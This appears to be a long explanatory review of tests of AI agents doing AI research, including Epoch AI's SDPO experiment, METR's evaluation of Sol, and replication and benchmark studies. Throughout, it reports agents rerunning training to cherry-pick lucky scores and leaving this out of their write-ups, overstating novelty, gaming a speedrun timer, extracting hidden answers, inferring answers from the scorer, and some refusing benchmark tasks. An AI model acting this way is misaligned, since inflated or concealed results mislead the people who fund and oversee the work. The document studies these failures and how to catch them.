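When their ideas failed to raise the score, both agents began repeating nearly identical training runs, and some repeats scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the metrics. Sol's write-up left them out.

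*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026), a study of the numbers in papers written by AI agents, adds that the agents in Epoch AI's test submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the reviewers corrected for this selection.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the techniques were, so a reader would have credited Sol's small gain to Sol's own mechanism and not to the methods it had probably copied. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model in the follow-up tests, likewise didn't mention that it had based its method on SDPO. A false impression of a gain is worse for a company than a false impression of novelty, because the company may spend money on a method that does nothing, while a method that isn't new may still be useful.

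### Why the best of many runs misleads

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an agent devises a useless method that scores the same as the baseline on average. Each run's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, and the human method beats the baseline by 8 points. A single run of the useless method has about a 16% chance of beating the baseline by at least one point. Over twenty runs, the chance that at least one does so is about 97%.

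The best of the twenty runs will be about 1.9 points above the baseline on average, which would pass for 23% of the human gain. The apparent gain keeps growing with more runs, although more and more slowly:

| Runs of the useless method | Average lead of the best run, in points | Apparent share of an 8-point human gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 13% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 31% |

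Picking the best result for each dataset makes this worse. Suppose the final score is the average of the scores on four datasets, each of which varies independently by two points. The average then varies by one point, as before. If the agent picks the run with the best average out of twenty, it gains 1.87 points by luck. If it instead picks the best of the twenty results on each dataset, it gains 3.73 points, or 47% of the human gain.

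Researchers also try many things and keep the best, and there is nothing wrong with that when the candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how far the winner's measured lead overstates its real one:

average overstatement = (1 − r) × s × k

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, r is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and k depends only on the number of candidates (1.87 for twenty). With twenty runs of one useless method, r is zero and the whole lead is luck. If an agent instead tests twenty different ideas whose real quality varies as much as the noise does, r is one half and s is 1.41, so the winner leads the average idea by 2.64 points, and half of that lead is real.

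A lucky run can sometimes produce a better model that a company could use, because some of the luck is in the training and not in the test questions. But the method didn't cause that improvement, so the next person to use the method can't count on getting it.

Chance differences between training runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating one training recipe with only the seed changed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The scores on a 1,000-question test varied about twice as much as one would expect from the test's limited size alone. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar problem with image generators. For the largest model, the luckiest run needed one million training steps to reach the quality that the unluckiest run reached after two million. Someone who compared only those two runs could wrongly credit a method that had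 no effect with doubling the speed of training.

### How to test a gain fairly

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and report their mean. The uncertainty of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In the invented example, the mean of twenty runs would usually fall within 0.45 points of the true value, or about 6% of the human gain. Averaging the same twenty runs that make a useless method look good can therefore show that it is useless.

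Another remedy is to choose the best candidate and then test it again from scratch, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to new runs. vineeth98, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, runs a contest in fast fine-tuning and reruns every record three times with fresh seeds before counting it. New test questions also help, because an agent that reuses the same questions gradually selects for whatever happens to suit them. Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best. When they measured the gains on 64 questions not used in the selection, the average bias disappeared. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small fresh test remains imprecise.

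An agent can also measure the noise before it starts. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to see how much the score varies by chance. It counts a gain as an improvement only if it is clearly larger than that variation.

The baseline's score should be chosen the same way as the new method's. Comparing the best of twenty runs of the new method with an ordinary run of the baseline gives the new method an unfair advantage. Hübotter and colleagues also reported best scores, but for both SDPO and GRPO, so most of the luck should cancel out.

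All of this requires a record of every run, including the bad ones. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that selective reporting is a greater risk with AI systems than with human researchers, because an AI system can quickly produce many candidates and pick the most favourable. To detect this, the researchers assign scores so that the candidate with the best validation score (the score that a system may use for choosing) has the worst score on the final test, and vice versa. A system that chooses properly still picks the candidate with the best validation score, while one that uses the final test scores switches to the candidate with the best test score.

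### Omission, reward hacking or confusion

Epoch AI has only weak evidence that any agent made an outright false statement. The submitted scores seem to have come from real training runs. Fable 5 came closest to a false statement when it claimed an improvement, because its score was higher but not as a result of its technique.

The evidence for misleading omission is much stronger. An omission is misleading if the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion, and knowing about the reruns clearly would. The reviewers could see this by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts, without knowing why the agents had left things out. Sol's case is clearer than Fable 5's, because Fable 5's passing mention gave a careful reader a reason to ask questions.

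Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It concerns the experiments more than the write-up, so an agent that disclosed all its reruns could still have been reward hacking. Owen and Bye think the reruns probably were reward hacking, because the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway.

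That also makes simple confusion an unlikely explanation for the reruns, though a more plausible one for the overstated novelty. An agent may describe a mechanism at length just because it spent most of its time building it, much as human researchers tend to overrate their own ideas. An agent may also recognise a problem during a long project and fail to account for it when writing the report much later.

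Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing, which doesn't fit well with a plan to hide them, while Sol's silence could be either concealment or carelessness. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from the reruns whatever the motive, because a lucky score isn't evidence that a method works. The motive matters more for future models, because confusion may become rarer as models improve, while deliberate deception would be harder to catch in a more capable model.

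### Fable 5 in the CIFAR speedrun

Fable 5 also inflated its results in a 2026 speedrun, though it made some real progress there. The task was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, as quickly as possible on one chip. The best existing solution took 1.978 seconds. Fable 5 improved on it by training on smaller versions of the pictures at first, a trick that was common in other image-training contests but new to this one. Auditors ran its best solution 200 times and credited it with 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement. The timer used during the contest had shown a 22.0% improvement.

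The auditors then worked out how much the illegitimate changes would have reduced the best solution's time. Fable 5 had moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started, which would have brought the time down to 1.766 seconds. Choosing faster machines could have brought it down further, to 1.726 seconds. Of the total saving of 0.252 seconds, 0.150 seconds (about 60%) came from legitimate changes.

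Searching for faster machines is another way of picking the best of many runs, but here the luck came from the hardware. In one attempt, Fable 5 searched for about sixty rounds. The contest partly guarded against this by averaging the results of identical files. In another attempt, however, Fable 5 submitted copies with trivial differences, so each one counted as a new entry and their results weren't averaged together.

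Fable 5 used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm or the code, so it seems to have known that the other savings were not real improvements in training. The auditors had the impression that it still didn't regard them as cheating. It often turned to these tricks after receiving an automatic message to keep improving a solution it considered finished. Epoch AI's agents likewise began their reruns when struggling to make progress, so pressure to continue without a good idea may be part of the cause.

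One of Fable 5's final reports in the speedrun gave the starting time as about 12 seconds, although the agent's first scored solution had taken about 2.17 seconds. The report also listed parts of the existing solution among Fable 5's own achievements.

### METR's evaluation of Sol

Sol's results can change completely depending on how evaluators treat cheating. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, tried to estimate Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

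| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the general trend, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

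METR also noted that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was so easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would probably show up too. A later model with fewer visible problems might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

Sol's conduct in Epoch AI's test was less blatant. Rerunning an experiment is not an exploit and is often good practice, so a reviewer who looks only for exploits and stolen answers would miss what Sol did. In both tests, though, Sol's result depended on which parts of its work people decided to count, as when they corrected its share of the gains to 15%.

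### What checking costs

Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which undercuts the value of using agents for it. How much it does so depends on how long a check takes and how often the work holds up:

checking time per sound result = time per check ÷ share of results that hold up

Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to do a project alone and 8 hours to check an agent's version of it. If half of the agent's projects are sound, the researcher spends an average of 16 hours checking for each sound result, and the agent saves a lot of time. If only one in ten is sound, the checking takes 80 hours per sound result, and working alone would be faster. In this invented example, the agent saves time only if more than a fifth of its results are sound.

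Some current agents may fall below that level. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers, or 16%, on an integrity check. At 8 hours per check, that would mean 51 hours of checking for each paper that passes. But in a sample of 30 papers, a different AI judge passed twice as many as the first. If that held for the whole set, the figure would fall to about 26 hours, so whether the agents save time depends on how strict the judge is. Passing also doesn't mean that a paper is scientifically valuable.

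Software can do part of the checking by running an agent's method and the baseline ten more times each. If each run took 24 GPU-hours, as the SDPO paper's science runs did, this would take 480 GPU-hours, or 16% of what each agent had in Epoch AI's test. The reruns would probably have shown, without anyone reading Fable 5's transcript, that its gain was noise.

Tracing a paper's numbers back to the agent's files is hard to automate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people label 256 numerical claims from the agents' papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only looks for the number somewhere in the files therefore accepts 87–95% of these errors. The researchers built a stricter program that also checks whether the context matches. People agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals, but it approved only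 about a quarter of all the claims. Most of the others were also sound, so someone would still have to check them.

Even a perfect version of that program could miss what Epoch AI's agents did. If an agent reports only the best score of twenty runs, tracing that score to its run would not reveal the other nineteen. A checker would also need the full list of runs. Judging whether a method is new takes still more work.

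Leaving checks until the end of a long project is risky, because an agent may build each new step on the last one that seemed to work. Hu and Tang show mathematically that a system can get steadily worse while every change it accepts appears to be an improvement. This happens if all the proposed changes are equally harmful and the system keeps whichever one scores best in a noisy test. In their experiments, only 4–39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. A lasting decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the runs they had registered in advance.

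Checking an agent's work takes much less effort when a person works with it throughout and the result is easy to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours. This shows that a model that misreports its own research can still be a better assistant than its predecessor, though the study doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

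## Reproducing a method the model already knows

Epoch AI also tried its task on agents that knew about SDPO, and they fell short of it too. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which were released while Owen and Bye were finishing their write-up and whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. In a separate experiment, it gave Fable 5 the paper's text. Owen and Bye expected these agents to find the task easier because they no longer had to think of the idea.

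GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented one substantive change as its main novelty, although that change added little to its score. Fable 5 had the most help because it had a paper's full text, which is more reliable than memory, but it didn't reach the SDPO paper's score either.

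### What the models remembered

The newer models' release dates suggest that they had seen the SDPO paper in training, and Owen and Bye also found signs that the models remembered its details. The clearest sign is that Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" while building its method, which an agent that had never heard of the technique would have had no reason to do.

The search shows only that Astra knew the method's name, but the partial reimplementation shows that it also knew how at least part of the method works. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memorisation. The score is poor evidence of whether Astra could invent a technique. It is better evidence that Astra can recall a relevant recent paper and get some benefit from it, as human researchers constantly do, though they are expected to cite the paper.

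Astra is a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol and may be better at research, so comparing the two doesn't show how much Astra's knowledge of SDPO helped. Fable 5 allows a cleaner comparison because it attempted the task both with and without the paper. Without the paper, it had not improved on the baseline.

### Why knowing the method was not enough

None of the agents that had the idea behind SDPO matched it, so lacking a good idea can't be the only reason agents fell short in the main test. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them.

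Besides writing the code, an agent that knows how SDPO works still has to choose the settings, notice when a bad score comes from its own mistake, and decide how many more experiments to run on a disappointing method. One wrong setting can make SDPO perform worse than GRPO, and Fable 5.1 may have had a similar problem. A researcher who remembered that a published method had worked would normally suspect a mistake in their own version before giving up on the method.

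Another possible explanation for the low scores is the wording of the task. Epoch AI asked for a novel technique, so an agent that recognised SDPO had a reason not to copy it faithfully. This could explain why Astra reimplemented only part of it and why Fable 5.1 emphasised a change that hardly mattered. But it doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, which it did after negative results and not because the method was already known.

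The newer models may also have recalled the paper poorly. A model can recall that SDPO uses a self-teacher but not how quickly the self-teacher should change. It may even recall a mistake, since the first version of the paper contained an error in one formula. Poor recall could explain the results of both Astra and Fable 5.1, but not those of Fable 5, which had access to the paper's text.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, so anyone repeating the work, even with the full text, has to explore to recover the missing details. This plausibly explains Fable 5's trouble but only partly excuses it. Filling in such gaps is a normal part of carrying out an idea, and a good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours could test many of the possible settings.

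A more serious problem is that the published gain may be hard for anyone to reproduce. Owen and Bye compared the agents' results with those in the original paper. But SDPO's small lead over GRPO at five hours had already disappeared when Li and colleagues repeated some of the paper's experiments, so a faithful implementation in a different codebase might also fall short of the published score. The best check would be for a person to implement SDPO in the same codebase as the agents and measure how much of the gain remains.

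The agents may also have spent their computing time badly. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 did so in another 2026 test, which gave it six days and $3,000 of computing credit to work on the research question of an unpublished paper. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese reprint of an article from the publisher of *Nature*, reports that the agent left much of its time and computing power unused, settled on a hypothesis too early and failed to go back when its method didn't work. Fable 5.1 may have made the opposite mistake by dropping a good method too soon. Both are failures to judge what an experiment shows, so this explanation mostly describes what the execution problem is.

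*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents in that same test needed no human help with the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions. If that also holds for Epoch AI's agents, writing and running the code was probably easier for them than deciding what to run next and what to conclude from the results.

Of these explanations, only poor execution fits all three follow-up runs by itself. But three runs on one paper are weak evidence, especially since the causes may have differed between runs. Testing reproduction directly, on many papers, gives a better idea of how common the problem is.

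### Replica and the Faraday agent

Tests of this kind go back to PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to rebuild the experiments of AI papers and a judge grades them against a detailed list of criteria. Replica, which Falck and colleagues built at the company Inherent in 2026, has many more tasks (310, from 100 well-known papers), but each is small. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to run the experiment and produce the figure.

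The agent has 60 minutes and one seventh of a GPU, or about 0.14 GPU-hours. Each agent in Epoch AI's main test had roughly 21,000 times as much. Many of the original experiments don't fit into the smaller budget, so the agent has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim. Designing one takes some of the judgement that research needs, but a bad choice wastes minutes instead of days.

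An AI judge gives each attempt five scores between 0 and 1 and averages them. The scores cover:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

An agent can't do well on Replica just by producing a picture that looks right. In a made-up example, an agent that skips the experiment and draws a curve that happens to look right gets 1.0 for the resemblance, 0.2 for supporting the claim, 0.1 for its use of the budget and 0 for the other two, which averages 0.26.

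Falck and colleagues used Replica both to test agents and to train one. Their agent, Faraday, is a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that they trained with a variant of GRPO, using the judge's scores as rewards. Faraday can hand programming work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the much larger GPT-5.5. The training tasks came from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks came from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

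Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% better than Opus 4.8's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. The 60% is the fairer figure because Faraday had trained on tasks like the machine learning ones.

Faraday used GPT-5.5 as its programmer and still did better than GPT-5.5 working alone, so the difference can't come from a stronger programmer. A better prompt for GPT-5.5 closed only a little of the gap. Falck and colleagues found that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism behind a paper's claim, while the other agents sometimes hard-coded the expected output. Faraday also scaled down experiments in ways that stayed true to the paper, and it avoided shortcuts that would make its results look better. A fairly small model learned to work this way through training, which suggests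 that poor execution may be easier to fix than a lack of ideas.

Faraday was trained on the judge's scores, so part of its lead may come from learning what the judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the grading criteria from Faraday during training. They also paid experts, all current or former doctoral students, to rank attempts by different agents. Across 117 rankings, the experts also preferred Faraday's attempts where the judge had put Faraday ahead. These rankings support the finding that Faraday did better, but they are weaker evidence of how much better.

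### PaperBenchX

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from the company UniPat AI and Peking University, presents a harder test of several models, including all four from Epoch AI's experiments. Its 93 tasks come from electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. In each task, the agent gets a published paper, a description of the result to reproduce and the field's specialised software. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

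The agent submits a package of code that must regenerate the whole result. The evaluators delete everything the agent's runs produced, run the package from scratch and grade only the output. This catches an agent that reports a number it can't reproduce. An expert solved every task beforehand within the same resource limits, so an agent can't fail just because a task is impossible.

The score is a weighted average:

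score = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. A paper counts as fully reproduced if the overall score is above 90%. The criteria fall into three groups. Modelling covers whether the agent set up the right experiment, execution covers whether it ran the experiment properly, and validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim. "Execution" has a narrower meaning here than in Owen and Bye's conclusion, where it covers all three groups.

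| Model | Average score | Fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11.8% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |

Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers, more than any of the other nine models. For 71 of the papers, none of the ten models managed a full reproduction. The order of the top three is uncertain because less than 1.2 points separate their average scores. One Fable model also refused 11 tasks and the other refused 13, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did those tasks instead. Sol graded the criteria that needed scientific judgement, including those for its own work.

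The 90% threshold explains why there were so few full reproductions even though the average score was near 60%. The median task has 38 criteria. If they all had equal weight, an agent could fail three and still pass, but not four. An agent that met each criterion 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 16% of such tasks. A few small errors can therefore make a reproduction fail, just as one wrong setting can make some training methods break down.

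Validation was the weakest group for every model. An agent can do most of the work and still fail to reproduce the result. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, reports that Astra spent 2.8 hours trying to reproduce the design of eight small phone antennas and completed two simulations, both of which settled on stable answers. Astra had written one key dimension into a parameter file but had not applied it to the simulated structure. The antennas then failed the main performance checks. In another antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of a port after its last full run and submitted the package without running everything again. It had also left out a square in a formula, and it scored zero on validation.

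Low validation scores don't always mean that an agent is bad at checking its results, because a small mistake in the setup can lower the modelling score only slightly and still ruin the final numbers. But the agents often had evidence of such a mistake and submitted anyway. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 passed the threshold for full reproduction.

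Taking more turns didn't reliably raise scores. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Astra averaged 349 turns for almost the same score, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 but scored only 45.5%. *PAPERBENCHX* suggests that some long attempts were repeated trial and error, or continued work on an experiment that was wrong from the start. If the agents in Epoch AI's follow-up tests had similar problems, a larger budget would not have helped them much.

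The 14% does not estimate how often an agent could reproduce a paper like SDPO, because none of the tasks involves training language models and the results vary widely by field. The ten models averaged 84% in computational materials science but only 34% on radio-frequency filters. AI agents have probably had far more practice with ordinary machine learning code than with antenna software. Both on these tasks and with SDPO, though, the agents did a lot of competent work and then trusted results they should have questioned.

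### Did the agents fail to reproduce new research?

News accounts that describe Epoch AI's finding this way are right at least that no agent reached the SDPO paper's score, including the one that had the paper's text. That result is discouraging for a company that hopes to give an agent a new paper and get back a working improvement.

But the description is wrong about the main test and the 15% figure that usually accompanies it. A reader who takes 15% as a measure of reproduction will think that Sol had instructions and failed to follow them, when Sol had never seen the paper. This matters because an agent that can't follow a paper is of little use even as an assistant, while one that can't match a good new invention may still be very useful.

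The description also only loosely fits the follow-up tests. Epoch AI asked those agents for a novel technique and measured how well it performed, so an exact copy of SDPO could have scored well but would not have been novel. A direct test would have the agent implement SDPO as published and would compare its score with that of the original code run on the same chips. It would also use several papers, because one method that is unusually sensitive to its settings can make an agent look worse at reproduction than it is.

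## What other tests of AI research have found

AI agents do their best research when they can use a program to check quickly whether each attempt has worked. Given a clear score to raise, they have beaten human researchers in some experiments and made modest progress in others. They have mostly done badly without one, although few studies have tested this. A clear score is not enough, though, since Epoch AI's agents had one and still did badly.

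### Clear score, strong results

One of the strongest results comes from Anthropic, on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, which are often wrong. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered:

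performance gap recovered = (new method's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score of the strong model trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

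The conditions suited the agents. Each training run took less than two hours, and an agent could submit predictions to a scoring program any number of times. The agents also shared their findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different broad direction to start from, because otherwise the agents settled on a few familiar ideas and progressed more slowly. The two numbers don't compare agents and people on fully equal terms, since the people were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

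Unlimited scoring also made reward hacking easy. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the correct answers from the score by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On a set of programming problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours.

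Such tricks probably don't fully explain the 0.97, because the winning method also worked on maths and programming data that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked on maths but failed on programming. Another of the top methods had worked on small models, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, the model's score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly.

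A follow-up helps explain why the agents did so well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem, and each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring program checked their code before it ran. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

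For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and both groups reached similar scores. For these problems, being able to test and revise ideas seems to have mattered more than the idea the agents started with.

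Agents have also succeeded when each attempt was expensive. A-EVO Lab's *An AI ran the post-training loop for a 30B model* describes a system that entered a public NVIDIA contest to improve the reasoning of a model with 30 billion parameters. People built the starting setup, and the system then ran four rounds without human help, each with eight agents. Its model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries. The top human team scored 0.87, and the leading scores were so close that a little luck could have moved the system several places up or down.

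The system's internal score stopped being useful in the third round, when it rose to 0.93 while the contest score was only 0.85. The system then looked for changes that raised the contest score even if they lowered its internal score, and the contest score rose to 0.86 in the fourth round. Epoch AI's agents, by contrast, kept collecting gains that they knew were false. It probably helped that A-EVO Lab's system could check itself against an outside score. A-EVO Lab acknowledges that this result comes from one contest and one base model, and that nobody has repeated it.

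### Clear score, mixed results

Models can perform very differently on the same kind of task. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 cut the number of steps to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap to the record. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and the older GPT-5.5 8.1%.

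To claim a record, an agent had to train its method eight times on seeds it couldn't change, and the average result had to beat the target quality by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. This rule kept agents from claiming a record with one lucky training run, but the agents' own performance still varied. Two runs by the same model ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, or 8% of the gap. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so its figures reflect a model's better runs more than its average. Fable 5's lead is too large to be explained by these differences between runs.

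Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas. The weaker ones often dropped an idea after a single bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. The stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. When Fable 5 found no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

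Post-training has been harder for agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave each agent a base model with no post-training, and ten hours on one chip with internet access to raise its score on a benchmark. The test used four base models and seven benchmarks, and the agents got no starting code. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6% and GPT-5.2 with 21.4%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the base models averaged 51.1%.

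Agents did beat the developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, a form of tool use. Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for general use, while the agent was training for only one benchmark. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that somebody else had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues gave those attempts the score of the untrained model.

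Newer models have not solved the problem. In the post-training task of Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), last updated in October, each agent had 30 hours on sixteen chips to improve an open model's answers to finance questions. Only seven of 27 agents raised the model's score from its starting 35.4%, and eighteen lowered it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it the most, to 44.5%. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two agents from Epoch AI's main test, lowered it slightly, to 34.3% and 33.8%.

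The feedback in this task was clear but imprecise. Agents got 27 sample questions, and Vals AI graded their submissions on 126 others. With 27 questions, chance moves a score of 35% by about nine points, as much as the winner gained, so an agent that trusted the sample could easily keep a harmful change. Fable 5.1 avoided this by testing its candidates more strictly. It rejected both models it had trained, submitted the original model with better instructions and reached 40.0%.

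The best agents matched published human work on another of the index's tasks, which gave more reliable feedback. Each agent had 24 hours on one chip to improve a program that trains a small language model, and all of them succeeded. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the published result that Vals AI had chosen as its reference, although that result dates from 2019 and used a somewhat different setup. The number of experiments mattered little. Sol ran 114 and finished behind most of the others, while Fable 5.1 ran 47 and came fourth.

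The broadest of these tests is RSI Bench, from December 2026. Yi and Gosai ran 13 models three times on each of its 45 tasks, with at most 12 GPU-hours per attempt. Agents could check their validation score as often as they liked, but a hidden test determined the final grade. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. The agents made real progress on post-training and infrastructure, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first large training run. Yi and Gosai saw agents stop early, test the wrong ideas and resort to shortcuts.

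### How rarely agents invent a new mechanism

An agent can score high on most of these tests without a new idea. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure invention more directly in *MLS-Bench*, which has 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent may change only one part of a system, such as the formula that guides training, and the result has to hold in at least three settings. The evaluation rejects submissions that win by making the model too large. The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods.

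The best agent, again built on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 points, compared with 42.6 for the best human method on each task. The agent would have scored higher on average if it had resubmitted the best method it was shown instead of trying to improve on it. It did beat the human methods in robotics and optimisation. The models were from early 2026 and had only three test runs per task, so newer agents with more time would probably do better.

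Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Few components were actually new, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should work. GPT-5.4 tried the most unusual ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty. When Lyu and colleagues asked the agents to tune methods instead of inventing new ones, the weaker models improved, while the two strongest did about equally well either way.

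More attempts helped on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder task, extra search never reached the best human method. Two techniques that used repeated feedback raised scores in the settings the agent could see but lowered them in the hidden ones. The small budget therefore did not fully explain the lack of new ideas.

### No clear score, poor results

Much research has no score to raise. A scientist may have to decide what evidence would settle a question, or whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a paper whose core team is mostly at Princeton University, tests this kind of work with a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The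 agent can't have memorised the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The question in the first was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the numbers inside the model. The goal in the second was an alarm that detects, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and could search the web, rent chips and assign work to other agents.

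The authors of the first paper gave the agent's version 2 out of 6, a reject, and those of the second gave theirs 1, a strong reject. They did find the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, and similar to their own early approaches. What went wrong came later, and the researchers sorted it into five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and then treated the weak negative results as findings.
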